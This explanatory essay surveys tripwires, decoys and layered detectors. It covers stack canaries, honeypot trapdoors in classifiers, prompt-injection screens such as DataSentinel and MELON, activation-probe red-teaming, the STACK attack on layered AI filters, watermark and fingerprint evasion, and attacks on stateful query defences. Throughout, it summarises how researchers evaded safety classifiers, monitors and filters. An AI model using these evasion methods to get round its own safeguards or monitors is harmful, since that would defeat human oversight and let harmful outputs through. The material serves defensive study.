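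Security engineers do this by planting things that nobody has an honest reason to touch. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and made-up credentials as examples. It also describes honeywords, which are decoy passwords that a website stores next to each real one. If each account has 19 decoys, a thief who steals and cracks the password file has a 1 in 20 chance of picking an account's real password, and any other choice sets off an alarm. Knowing about honeywords doesn't improve the thief's odds, provided the decoys look like passwords that people choose.

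Nick Bostrom applied the word "tripwire" to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His tripwires are tests that run on an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if they detect signs of dangerous activity. One of his examples is a network port that appears to lead to the internet but triggers a shutdown.

### A secret value in memory

Some programs have a bug called a buffer overflow, which lets an attacker send more data than the program has reserved space for. The extra data overwrites neighbouring memory, including the return address, which determines what the program runs next. To detect this, the program puts a secret number called a canary just before the return address. Data that spills over into the address also changes the canary. The program checks the canary before it uses the address, and shuts down if the value is wrong.

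On a 64-bit system the canary has eight bytes, each with 256 possible values. An attacker who must guess all eight at once faces 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. But many servers start a new process after a crash to keep the service available, and the new process may have the same canary as the old one.

*Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay et al., 2014) describes how this lets an attacker test one byte at a time. The attacker overwrites only the first byte, trying different values until the server doesn't crash, then moves on to the next byte. Each byte takes at most 256 guesses, and these add across bytes instead of multiplying, so the whole canary takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, and about half that on average.

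Bittau and colleagues extended the method to the random memory addresses that also protect a program. On 64-bit Linux, finding an address took an average of 640 requests, compared with about 134 million for guessing the whole address at once. Their complete attack took over each of three test servers in under 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes. At each step, the attacker learned only whether the server had crashed.

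A longer canary would barely help, since 16 bytes would take at most 4,096 guesses. The effective fix is to choose a new random canary after every crash. A wrong guess then makes everything the attacker has learned useless, so the attacker must guess all eight bytes correctly in a row, a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance. *DynaGuard* (Petsios, 2015) traces the byte-by-byte technique back to 2006 and proposes a fresh canary for every new process. Because the new process starts as a copy of the old one, the system must also update the canaries copied into its memory.

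### Surviving repeated attempts

Suppose the defender catches each attempt with probability d, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of making n attempts without getting caught is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

| Chance of getting caught per attempt | Chance of surviving 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

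Even an alarm that misses 95% of attempts will stop almost any attacker who needs 100 attempts. Guessing a stack canary byte by byte causes about 1,000 crashes. If each crash had just a 1% chance of making an administrator block the attacker, only about one attack in 23,000 would succeed.

An attacker might also succeed before the alarm goes off. If each attempt has a probability s of succeeding and a separate probability d of ending the attack, the chance of success is

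s / (s + d).

With s = 1% and d = 5%, this is one in six. If the alarm has no consequences, the same attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding within 500 attempts.

The survival formula applies to honest users too. If a check fires on 0.1% of innocent requests, someone who makes 1,000 such requests has a 63% chance of setting it off at least once. A misuse classifier with that false-positive rate may be accurate enough to block single requests, but not to close accounts at the first alarm.

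The formula also assumes that the operator sees every attempt, that d stays the same, and that a caught attacker can't come back under another name. Someone who knows about the tripwire will look for ways to break these assumptions.

### Decoys for AI agents

An attacker who already has a working route has little reason to explore, so it may never trigger a decoy placed elsewhere. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on small language models attacking a mock records service, where one page leaked a real access key. In the first runs, the decoys were elsewhere on the service and included a backup file with a fake key. The attacking model never touched them, and it took the real key and exported the records in six requests. This happened in both set-ups with decoys, though Ghifiardi ran each only once.

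For the main experiment, Ghifiardi used another model and put the decoy key where the real one had been.

| Set-up | Sessions in which the attacker exported records | Sessions in which the system blocked the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page shows a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak was enough to prevent the theft. The decoy helped by identifying the attacker, which would matter more on a real network, where the attacker could then look for other weaknesses. In the one session without a block, the model tried a key the system didn't recognise and then ran out of turns.

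Ghifiardi didn't test attackers who expected decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out that attacking agents can recognise decoy systems, and that some researchers have let agents skip any computer they suspect is a decoy. But as with honeywords, a decoy can work against someone who knows about it if it looks the same as the real thing, because an attacker who avoids every suspicious key also gives up the real ones.

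AI agents also weaken the assumption that honest users never touch a decoy. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy key it found and was blocked. Ghifiardi therefore recommends limited and reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block in these experiments. In a separate test, the system blocked an attacker about 0.3 seconds after a decoy login began, while another user's 100 requests all went through.

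### Trapdoors in image classifiers

An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can calculate slight changes to a picture that make the classifier give it a wrong label of the attacker's choice. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) deliberately added weaknesses to a classifier as bait for this search.

Researchers trained an image classifier to assign each label whenever a picture contained that label's own faint pattern of small squares, which they called a trapdoor. Saboteurs plant backdoors the same way. A trapdoor creates an easy route to the wrong label, so an attacker's search tends to lead to it even if the attacker doesn't know it exists.

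To detect attacks, the owner averages the classifier's internal activations over many pictures that contain a trapdoor. This average is the trapdoor's signature. The detector flags any new picture whose activations point in nearly the same direction as the signature.

Shan and colleagues tried six standard attacks on four tasks, including recognising road signs and faces. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the attack pictures at a false-positive rate of 5%. The trapdoors lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most about one percentage point. But a 5% false-positive rate is far too high for a tripwire, because an honest user who submits 100 pictures would have only a 0.6% chance of never setting it off.

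The standard attacks also made no attempt to avoid the trapdoors. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, defeated the basic version within two and a half hours of first looking at the code. His method changes the picture towards the wrong label while the classifier still gives the right one, and makes the picture's activations less like the signature once the label is wrong. The detector caught none of the attacks, even with a threshold that flagged 10% of unaltered pictures.

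Carlini found that an attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it by running an ordinary attack on many pictures and averaging the activations of the results. This works because the trapdoors reliably attract ordinary attacks, and the more reliably they do so, the more clearly the signature shows up in the average.

Shan and colleagues then changed the detector to compare only a random 5% of the activations, which the owner can reselect at any time. In a test on handwritten digits, this reduced the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%.

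The repair failed when Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked a version with random selection on a set of small colour photographs. Shan and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 2%. The new attack raised it to 100% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and still succeeded more than 90% of the time when the detector flagged half the unaltered pictures.

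Bryniarski and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the classifier and the detector, and could therefore practise in private. The survival formula doesn't help the operator in that case, because the operator never sees the failed attempts, only the finished picture.

Shan and colleagues had assumed the detector would stay secret. They also tested attackers who could only query the classifier and train an imitation of it. The imitation also learned the trapdoors, and the detector caught more than 95% of the resulting attacks. But these attackers used standard methods, so the test doesn't show how well trapdoors work against someone who tries to avoid them and loses access at the first alarm.

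### Asking a model to repeat a secret word

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI assistant will read, such as a command to forward the user's messages. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) screens each document with a separate model before the assistant reads it. The system instructs this model to repeat a random seven-character word and ignore the text that follows, which is the document. If the word is missing from the answer, the system flags the document, because something in it probably kept the model from following the instruction.

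Without special training, screening models wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean inputs and missed up to 21% of attacks. Liu, Jia and colleagues therefore trained the screening model to be unusually easy to distract. They alternated between improving a simulated attack and training the model to fail the word test under that attack. In their tests of existing attacks, the trained model's false-positive rate was close to zero and it missed at most 7% of attacks.

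A secret word of seven random letters has about eight billion possible values, too many to guess, but the attacker doesn't need to guess it because it is in the same prompt as the attacker's text. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a document can make the screening model give the expected answer without the attacker learning the word. A longer word would make no difference. A canary in memory is better protected, because overwriting it doesn't directly reveal its value.

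The researchers tested DataSentinel on seven kinds of injected task. It detected fewer than 13% of the attacks for six of them, and as few as 1.3% for one of those six. For the seventh, summarisation, it detected 53.5% of the attacks, and this was the task used to train the detector.

DataSentinel's special training made this weakness worse. Against an attack of this kind, the miss rate is

ε₁ + ε₂,

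where ε₁ is the chance that the screening model follows the defender's instruction despite the attack, and ε₂ is the chance that it follows the attacker's instruction. Both lead it to repeat the word. Training lowers ε₁ by making the model more likely to follow injected instructions, which raises ε₂. Choudhary and colleagues found that the trained model was only about 1% better than the original against existing attacks, and up to 88% worse against the new one.

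Nasr and colleagues used an automated attack to get past DataSentinel in every case they tested. In their example, the injected text made the malicious task the model's main job and the user's task a step within it. Liu, Jia and colleagues, who developed DataSentinel, had already reported that it works less well when the two tasks are the same.

A defence called MELON keeps a whole task secret. It runs the assistant once normally, then again with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise what the assistant has read. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the instruction to take it probably came from the document. Nasr and colleagues defeated MELON 76% of the time with an attack designed without knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Most of the attack's success therefore didn't depend on knowing the secret.

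### Probes as alarms

Probes take little compute, which makes them attractive as alarms. Blandfort and Graham (2025) tested a probe that flags high-stakes conversations in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*. A conversation is high-stakes if a bad answer could do serious harm. On ordinary test data, the probe ranked a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one about 91% of the time.

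The attacker was another language model, which wrote batches of conversations to fool the probe. After each batch, it learned which ones had worked and why. A third model judged whether each conversation really was high-stakes.

| Attacking model | Misses, first batch | Misses, second half of the test | False alarms, first batch | False alarms, second half of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 64% | 20% | 88% |
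| Llama-3.3-70B | 12% | 42% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 23% | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 4% | 0% | 7% |

For instance, GPT-5 learned that the probe often missed serious hospital matters described in a bland, procedural tone. Small purchases surrounded by alarming legal language often caused false positives.

In the first batch, the probe caught 92% of GPT-5's high-stakes conversations. If an attacker needed to get three messages past the probe and the results were independent, the chance of success would be about 1 in 2,000 at that batch's miss rate and about 1 in 4 at the later rate. But GPT-5 reached the later rate only because it could keep trying after setting off the alarm. If one alarm had ended the attack, GPT-5 would probably have had no chance to learn.

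False alarms are a separate problem. An attacker who can set off the probe with harmless text could flood reviewers with false reports, or hide such text in a document so the alarm interrupts someone else's session. The more drastic the response to a single alarm, the more damage these attacks would do.

These numbers come from one probe design and one subject, and the judge was itself a version of GPT-5. Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of its labels. They also tested a probe for a smaller model, this time requiring GPT-5 to write about particular subjects such as medicine or finance. The miss rate averaged 69%, but the false-alarm rate averaged only 28%, which varied from 3% to 51% depending on the subject.

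An alarm may also stay silent because it is broken. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied monitors that reason before giving a score. If their output limit is too low, they use it all on reasoning and return nothing, and the software may record a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to return a valid score half the time on harmless requests, but 117 on harmful requests with an added attack string. A limit that works well in everyday use could therefore fail during an attack, so Leong recommends treating an empty answer as a fault in the monitor.

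## Do several detectors multiply the attacker's work?

An operator who doesn't trust a single detector can install several. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the operator blocks a request if any of them flags it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss an attack is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the same attacks fool all three, the miss rate stays at 10%, the same as with one detector.

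Most real systems lie somewhere between these cases. For example, 5% of attacks might use a disguise that gets past every detector, while the detectors miss other attacks independently. Each detector still misses 10% of attacks overall, but together they miss slightly more than 5%. Adding more detectors can't bring that below 5% unless at least one of them can catch the disguised attacks.

Extra detectors also raise more false alarms. If each one independently flags 1% of innocent requests, the three together flag almost 3%. The operator could instead block a request only when all three flag it, which cuts false alarms to one in a million innocent requests. But the attacker then has to fool only one detector, and the miss rate rises to 27%.

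### How fast errors fall when they are independent

A majority vote can reduce both kinds of error. Assume that each of n detectors is wrong with probability e, that e is below one half and is the same for harmful and harmless inputs, and that the errors are independent. The majority is then wrong with probability at most

(4e(1 − e))^(n/2).

At e = 10% this limit is 0.6ⁿ, so each added detector lowers it by 40%. The actual error is smaller, at 2.8% for three detectors, 0.03% for 11 and about one in 740,000 for 21. For large n, the error shrinks roughly as 2^(−nE), where E is called the error exponent. At e = 10%, E is about 0.74 bits per detector.

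The exponent E falls as the detectors get worse. If an attacker can make each detector wrong half the time, 4e(1 − e) equals 1 and E is zero, so adding detectors doesn't help. The same thing happens to a binary watermark when half of its bits flip.

### What happens when the attacker chooses the inputs

The formula assumes that each detector errs at random on each attempt. But most detectors always give the same answer to the same input. If 0.1% of possible attacks get past all three detectors, someone who tries attacks at random will find one after about 1,000 attempts on average, and can then reuse it because all three detectors will miss it every time. The operator can therefore use the 0.1% figure to estimate how long a random search takes, but it is a poor guide to how much harm gets through afterwards.

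An attacker who has the detectors' weights can search much faster by adding the scores and attacking the total as if it came from a single detector. Fooling several detectors at once may take a larger change to the input, but the attacker doesn't need a separate search for each one.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences for image classifiers add up to a strong one. Two of the three combinations used components that their designers had chosen to work well together, and the third consisted of three independent defences. An adaptive attacker defeated all three combinations with only slight changes to the images.

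*ATHENA* (2020) later proposed combining many more weak defences. Each classifier learns from pictures altered by a different transformation, and the system combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. *ATHENA* reports that it was difficult to choose just two or three transformations that worked against every type of attack. A larger and more varied group should make it harder for one change to fool most of the classifiers, but they may still fail together when the attacker can design a change against the whole group.

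Error-correcting output codes organise the voters more systematically. Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri developed them in the 1990s to reduce ordinary classification mistakes. To choose among ten labels for a picture, a system might ask 15 yes-or-no questions about it, with a different pattern of answers for each label. If every pair of patterns differs in at least seven places, the system can correct up to three wrong answers. When each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, four or more are wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

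In 2019 Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami proposed such codes as a defence against deliberate attacks. A year later, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues broke this defence and 12 other published ones by adapting their attack to each. The code can correct any three errors, but an attacker can look for one change that causes four or more.

### Two layers, 2,000 trials or a million

Many AI services put their detectors in sequence. One filter checks the request, the model may refuse, and another filter checks the answer. Whether these layers add to the attacker's work or multiply it depends partly on whether a failed attempt reveals which layers it got past.

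Suppose it takes 1,000 trials to get past the request filter and another 1,000 to get past the answer filter. If the service reveals which filter blocked an attempt, the attacker can get past the first, keep what worked, and then get past the second, in 2,000 trials total. If all failures look the same, the attacker may have to try every candidate for the first filter with every candidate for the second, which takes up to 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 trials. A third such filter would raise the totals to 3,000 and up to a billion.

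The million is an upper limit. An attacker who has a copy of one filter can work out how to defeat it in private, and one who can time the responses may be able to tell which filter stopped the request. The 2,000 may be too low, because text added to defeat one filter can interfere with the text that defeats another.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a layered system and attacked it. They protected Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, with a request filter and an answer filter that both used Google's smaller Gemma 2. They let the system refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most real services could tolerate, which favoured the defence. The attacks used ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent purpose. An attack could reword each request 40 times, and it succeeded if any attempt produced an answer with the highest harm rating.

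| Attack | What the attacker knew about the layers | Success rate | Computing time on H100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard attack | Nothing | 0% | Not reported |
| Attack designed for layers | Which layer blocked each attempt | 71% | 507 hours |
| Attack developed on a different system | No direct feedback from each layer | 33% | 15 hours |

At a rental price of $3 an hour, 507 hours would cost about $1,500. The 0% result had made the system look secure because the standard attacks weren't designed to get past both the filters and the model. The layers still gave some protection, since the combined attack interfered with the model's answers and succeeded less often than the best standard attack did on the same model without filters.

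The 33% attack is in some ways more worrying. McKenzie and colleagues developed it on a substitute system, so it only had to send the target the 40 rewordings of each request, and an operator would be less likely to notice it. But to save time, they picked the most promising candidates by testing them on the target's individual filters, which an attacker without that access couldn't do. They suggest that the attacker could test candidates on the complete system instead, though that would take more queries. The attack also wouldn't have worked against a filter that checks the answer while the model is still writing it.

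The gap between 71% and 33% doesn't show how much an operator gains by hiding which layer blocked each attempt, because the two attacks also used different methods and amounts of computing. To measure that gain, researchers would have to run the same attack on the same system, with and without that information, and count the queries.

The researchers' summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), cautions that commercial systems probably use larger models and more training data than the researchers' filters did. But the researchers also found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time. Opus 4's service revealed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could work this out for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries.

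McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise operators to make all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write them. The service should also run every layer even after one flags a request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer flagged it. To make it harder to develop attacks on a substitute, operators should keep their filters and closely related models private, and train the filters on private data or build them from unpublished models.

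### Detectors that fail on different attacks

Additional detectors help more if they miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues looked for a combination of such detectors when they developed their newest Anthropic classifier system. They tested a probe and two classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not been used as training data. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of the ordinary chats in a public collection.

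Combining the two classifiers helped only modestly. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked substantially better than either alone. Their rankings of the attack attempts were also less similar than the two classifiers' rankings. This may be because the probe reads the protected model's activations. An attacker can disguise a request so that a smaller classifier can't decode it, but the protected model has to decode it well enough to answer.

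The deployed system combines scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A weighted average keeps the size of each score, which a vote would discard. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the final score is 0.65. With a threshold of zero, the system flags the exchange, although the classifier alone would have let it through.

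The system calculates this average only if the probe's score reaches a first threshold. If attackers stay below it, the probe is the only detector they have to fool. Cunningham and colleagues partly compensate by setting this threshold low, so that the probe sends the classifier more than 100 times as much traffic as the system finally flags. But if the second check noticeably delays the answer, an attacker could infer that the probe's score was high.

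The 7,000 exchanges were a fixed collection, so nobody was adapting attacks to the combination. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each pair using the same data they used to measure its performance. This probably mattered little for the probe and classifier, because equal weights worked nearly as well.

The bounty tests with human attackers don't settle the question either. If the system with the probe were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage system before it, it would still match or beat its observed result about half the time by chance. The probe's benefit against people who adapt to it therefore remains unproven.

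### A watermark and a fingerprint on the same file

A company that marks AI-generated media can attach signed metadata, embed a watermark, and store a fingerprint in a database. Here, a fingerprint is a code calculated from the finished file, not the secret questions that owners plant in models. If someone removes the metadata, a checker can use the watermark or fingerprint to find a stored copy of it.

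Each signal is evidence of something slightly different. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that users can easily remove signed metadata, so its absence is suspicious only if almost all media, including genuine photographs, normally carry it. A valid signature proves only that the metadata hasn't changed since it was signed with a particular key. The signed statement may still be false, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains.

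*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) considers a system that links all three signals through databases. In one of the strongest cases, the checker finds a valid watermark, follows it to the stored metadata, and confirms that a cryptographic hash in the metadata matches the file. If the hash doesn't match, someone may have edited the file or copied the watermark from another one. Comparing the signals can therefore reveal a problem that a watermark result of "present" would not show on its own.

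Earlier benchmarks tested watermarks and fingerprints separately. In October 2026, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured how often at least one of them survived on the same edited files. If a watermark works on a share w of the files and a fingerprint on a share f, and their failures are independent, at least one should work on

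1 − (1 − w)(1 − f)

of them. The last column below gives this prediction.

| Medium and fingerprint | Watermark worked | Fingerprint worked | At least one worked | Prediction if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, DINOv2 | 62% | 61% | 69% | 85% |
| Images, ISC21 | 62% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| Images, PDQ | 62% | 49% | 64% | 81% |
| Audio, Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% | 75% |
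| Video, ISCC | 92% | 62% | 92% | 97% |

With DINOv2, the watermark and the fingerprint both failed on 31% of the images, about twice the 15% expected if their failures were independent. Large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots, and pasting the picture onto another photograph defeated both. For audio, the failures were much closer to independent. For video, the fingerprint added almost nothing, but the video watermark had an easier test than the others because its detector only had to check for a known message.

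These were routine edits from a fixed list, so the percentages partly reflect which edits the researchers included. An attacker would choose an edit that defeats both signals, which could erase even the 7 points that the DINOv2 fingerprint added to the image watermark.

Fingerprints are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. With full access to the neural fingerprints, Kazempourradi and colleagues stopped every tested picture from matching its original by changing each colour value by at most 2 of its 255 steps. Slightly larger changes, designed to fool three neural fingerprints at once, also fooled some related ones, but not PDQ, an older method that uses no neural network. PDQ failed on every picture when a crop kept only the central 70% of each side. An attacker facing both kinds could probably crop the picture and then make the small changes, so the total work would be the sum of the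 two attacks rather than their product.

If a service accepts any one signal as proof of origin, a forger can fake whichever is easiest. ISC21 recovered the most images after ordinary edits, but changes of up to 4 steps made 87% of unrelated pictures match a registered picture of the attacker's choice. Extra signals can therefore make it harder to hide where a picture came from, but easier to attach a false origin to it. Requiring all the signals to agree would reverse this, because removing any one of them would break the match.

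Signals can also interfere with each other. Adding the watermark changed the image fingerprint from ISCC, an international standard, so much that 62% of the marked pictures no longer matched their originals. Services can avoid this by calculating the fingerprint after adding the watermark. They also need to check each watermark message against the database, because the image decoder found a valid-looking message in 2.7% of unmarked pictures.

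### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated media detectable by machine. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, explains how companies can comply. For images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, it generally requires marking with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, the only technology that meets the metadata requirements is C2PA, the industry standard behind content credentials.

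Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and very short text needs no mark. Fingerprints and logs of past outputs are optional, and neither is sufficient without other marks. The first draft had required both fingerprints and logs "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields' analysis, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The legal duty to mark content applies whether or not a company signs. It took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market.

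The code's reason for the second layer is that no single technique yet meets all the legal requirements, but it gives no figure for how much the layer adds. Companies must test their marks against deliberate attacks as well as ordinary edits, and under the code all the marks are judged together. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can use their own tests, which the authorities may review. The 69% that Kazempourradi and colleagues measured can't fill the gap, because it is for a watermark combined with a fingerprint rather than with metadata.

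Hiding where a picture came from means removing both the required watermark and the required metadata, which is probably little harder than removing the watermark alone. A screenshot removes the metadata, and the attacker can confirm this without querying a detector. The metadata helps more against forgers, who would need a signing key to produce a valid signature, but only if the checker doesn't accept a watermark by itself.

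The code also requires detection services to show, where technically feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. This helps a journalist judge the evidence, but it also lets an attacker work on one mark at a time, which McKenzie and colleagues advise operators to prevent. The disclosure matters little when one of the two marks is metadata anyone can read. With two hidden marks, it could reduce the attacker's work from the product of the effort each mark requires to the sum. Where the public may see the content, the detection service must generally be public too. The code encourages companies to limit how often people can query the service, but doesn't specify a limit.

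## Can a defender make each question expensive?

An operator can leave a detector's answer at one bit and still make attacks harder by restricting who may query it and how often, and by acting against people whose queries look suspicious. An honest user usually needs one answer about a file, while someone searching for the decision boundary may need thousands. It is hard to tell the two apart without driving honest users away.

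### Limits, delays and wrong answers

A limit on queries per file works only if the service can still recognise the file after a small change. For their code watermark, Choi and colleagues suggest counting how many characters differ from earlier submissions, refusing near-copies, and logging each user's queries. An attacker who renames one variable at a time would then get no answers. They would have to change the file heavily between queries, and might as well have a language model rewrite the whole program, which removes the watermark without any queries.

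Delaying each answer slows the attacker substantially only when queries depend on previous answers. To find the pattern of 1,000 plus and minus signs described earlier, the attacker needs about 20 queries in sequence to reach the threshold, but can then send the 1,000 single-pixel tests all at once. If every answer took an hour, the attack would take about 21 hours instead of 1,020. The same delay would make a journalist on deadline wait an hour to check one picture.

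The operator could also give some wrong answers. Suppose a detector is wrong 30% of the time for pictures near the threshold. Each answer then carries at most 1 − h(0.3) = 0.12 bits, so the attacker needs at least eight times as many queries. An attacker who asks each question 25 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 98% of the time. If the detector always repeats its wrong answer for a given picture, the attacker can submit slightly different versions of the picture instead.

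*Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2017) reports that attackers easily overcame such random boundaries by averaging, and that complicated boundaries usually make ordinary detection worse. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) describes how to get past the leading defence that distorts scores, then proposes a new one. In a misuse classifier, wrong answers have another drawback, since a random "not flagged" lets a harmful request through.

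### Noticing that someone is probing

A defender can watch for people who are looking for the decision boundary, rather than try to hide it. In *Are you threatening me?*, Barni, Comesana Alfaro and colleagues (2014) proposed two ways for a watermark detector to do this, and found that a few queries were enough to detect an attack. One method looks for an unusual number of queries close to the boundary. The other looks for pictures that lie on a straight line, which happens when an attacker blends a marked picture with an unmarked one and keeps halving the interval between them.

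An attacker who knows about the second method can hide the blends among ordinary pictures. Three queries can still be enough to reveal a line, because one is a blend of the other two, while honest users' pictures are unrelated. In a simulation, Tondi and colleagues' methods picked out three aligned queries hidden among 297 decoys. If an attacker must keep useful queries below one in 100 to avoid detection, a 20-step search along a single line is still possible, but it takes more than 2,000 queries.

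The simulated pictures were lists of 400 random numbers, which are easier to tell apart than photographs. When Tondi and colleagues used small blocks cut from real photographs, with four attack queries in each batch of eight, the scores for attacks and honest use overlapped. The scores overlapped less with larger blocks, so full pictures might reduce the overlap further.

Honest users can also produce suspicious patterns. When one video shot fades into another, for example, the frames in between blend two pictures. Also, not every attack searches along lines. Square Attack, for instance, changes random squares. Watching for queries near the boundary covers more attacks, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that an attacker who has reached the boundary is probably already close to success.

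### Remembering earlier queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2019) proposed a related defence for neural networks, which keeps a short numerical summary of every picture an account submits. If a new picture is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar earlier ones, the service bans the account. Defences with this kind of memory are called stateful.

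If a defence tracks queries separately for each account, an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a defence that instead compares each picture with recent queries from all accounts and refuses it if it is too similar. None of the standard attacks succeeded against it. However, it can also refuse honest users' pictures when they naturally look alike, as stills from a security camera do.

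However, a refusal is itself a yes-or-no answer. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted six known attacks to learn from refusals how similar two queries could be without being refused. The adapted attacks then kept their queries just far enough apart to avoid refusal while still learning from the classifier's answers. The attacks were tried on four stateful defences, and for every combination of defence and dataset, at least one succeeded at least 99% of the time.

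The added cost was small. One attack on a set of small pictures needed about 1,500 queries instead of 900, which added less than a dollar at commercial prices. In the most expensive case, where the attacker saw only labels and wanted one particular wrong label, the defence added about $18. Against the 2019 defence, an attacker could run an ordinary attack from 2 to 21 accounts.

Making Blacklight stricter did more harm to honest users than to attackers. When Feng and colleagues raised its similarity threshold, the share of innocent pictures refused rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In a preliminary test on text, Blacklight stopped an attack that swaps words for synonyms, but a version that spaced out its queries still succeeded 78% of the time, with about 20% of the words changed.

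Later designers changed what the memory records. The system in *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) evaluates related queries as a group instead of comparing pictures two at a time. Another, AdvQDet, uses a network trained to recognise a picture after an attacker has altered it. When it finds a match, it returns the stored answer for the earlier picture, so the attacker learns nothing new. AdvQDet detected Feng and colleagues' attack within three queries, and the attack never succeeded.

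Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, retested these two defences and a third, GWAD, all previously reported to let no attacks through. They beat GWAD on 99.8% of pictures using only a standard attack and a different way of measuring the size of the change. Against the other two, they surrounded the part of the picture they were altering with a border from a different photograph in every query, so that successive queries looked unrelated, then restored the original border at the end.

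| Defence | Largest change per colour value | Restarts | Pictures on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query provenance analysis | 5% | 0 | 34.5% |
| Query provenance analysis | 9% | 14 | 87.5% |
| AdvQDet | 5% | 0 | 21% |
| AdvQDet | 5% | 9 | 39% |
| AdvQDet | 9% | 21 | 75.5% |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | 9% | 21 | 49% |

The restarts matter because no service can store every query indefinitely. If it deletes its stored queries once a day, 21 restarts take three weeks. Random cropping helped because it often removed the disguise, and this result is the best evidence here that randomness can support a stateful defence.

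These attackers saw the classifier's scores. Ali and colleagues left the harder case, where the attacker sees only labels, for later work. The reported success rates may therefore overstate the danger to a service that answers only yes or no.

They also found that AdvQDet could be nearly useless for pictures that resemble one another. In a collection of traffic signs, it mistook 91% of the tested signs for a speed limit of 30 for repeats of a different sign. Requiring a closer match reduced this to 32%. A driver-assistance system could then receive the stored answer for the wrong sign. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes the trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms as fundamental to stateful defences.

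### A monitor with a secret key

All these defences give the attacker some answer. An operator can instead run a silent monitor, which records suspicious conversations for later review and tells the user nothing. The attacker can then practise only on a copy of the monitor, which is easy to get if the operator uses a safety classifier that anyone can download.

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) describes an attempt to make the copy less useful. The method uses a secret key to choose random directions in a model's activations, then trains the model so that its activations lean towards those directions when it gives a harmful answer and away from them otherwise. The monitor measures the lean and raises an alarm above a threshold. An ordinary probe looks for a direction that the model already has, so an attacker who trains another probe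 on the same model will probably find a similar one, but can't find the random directions this way.

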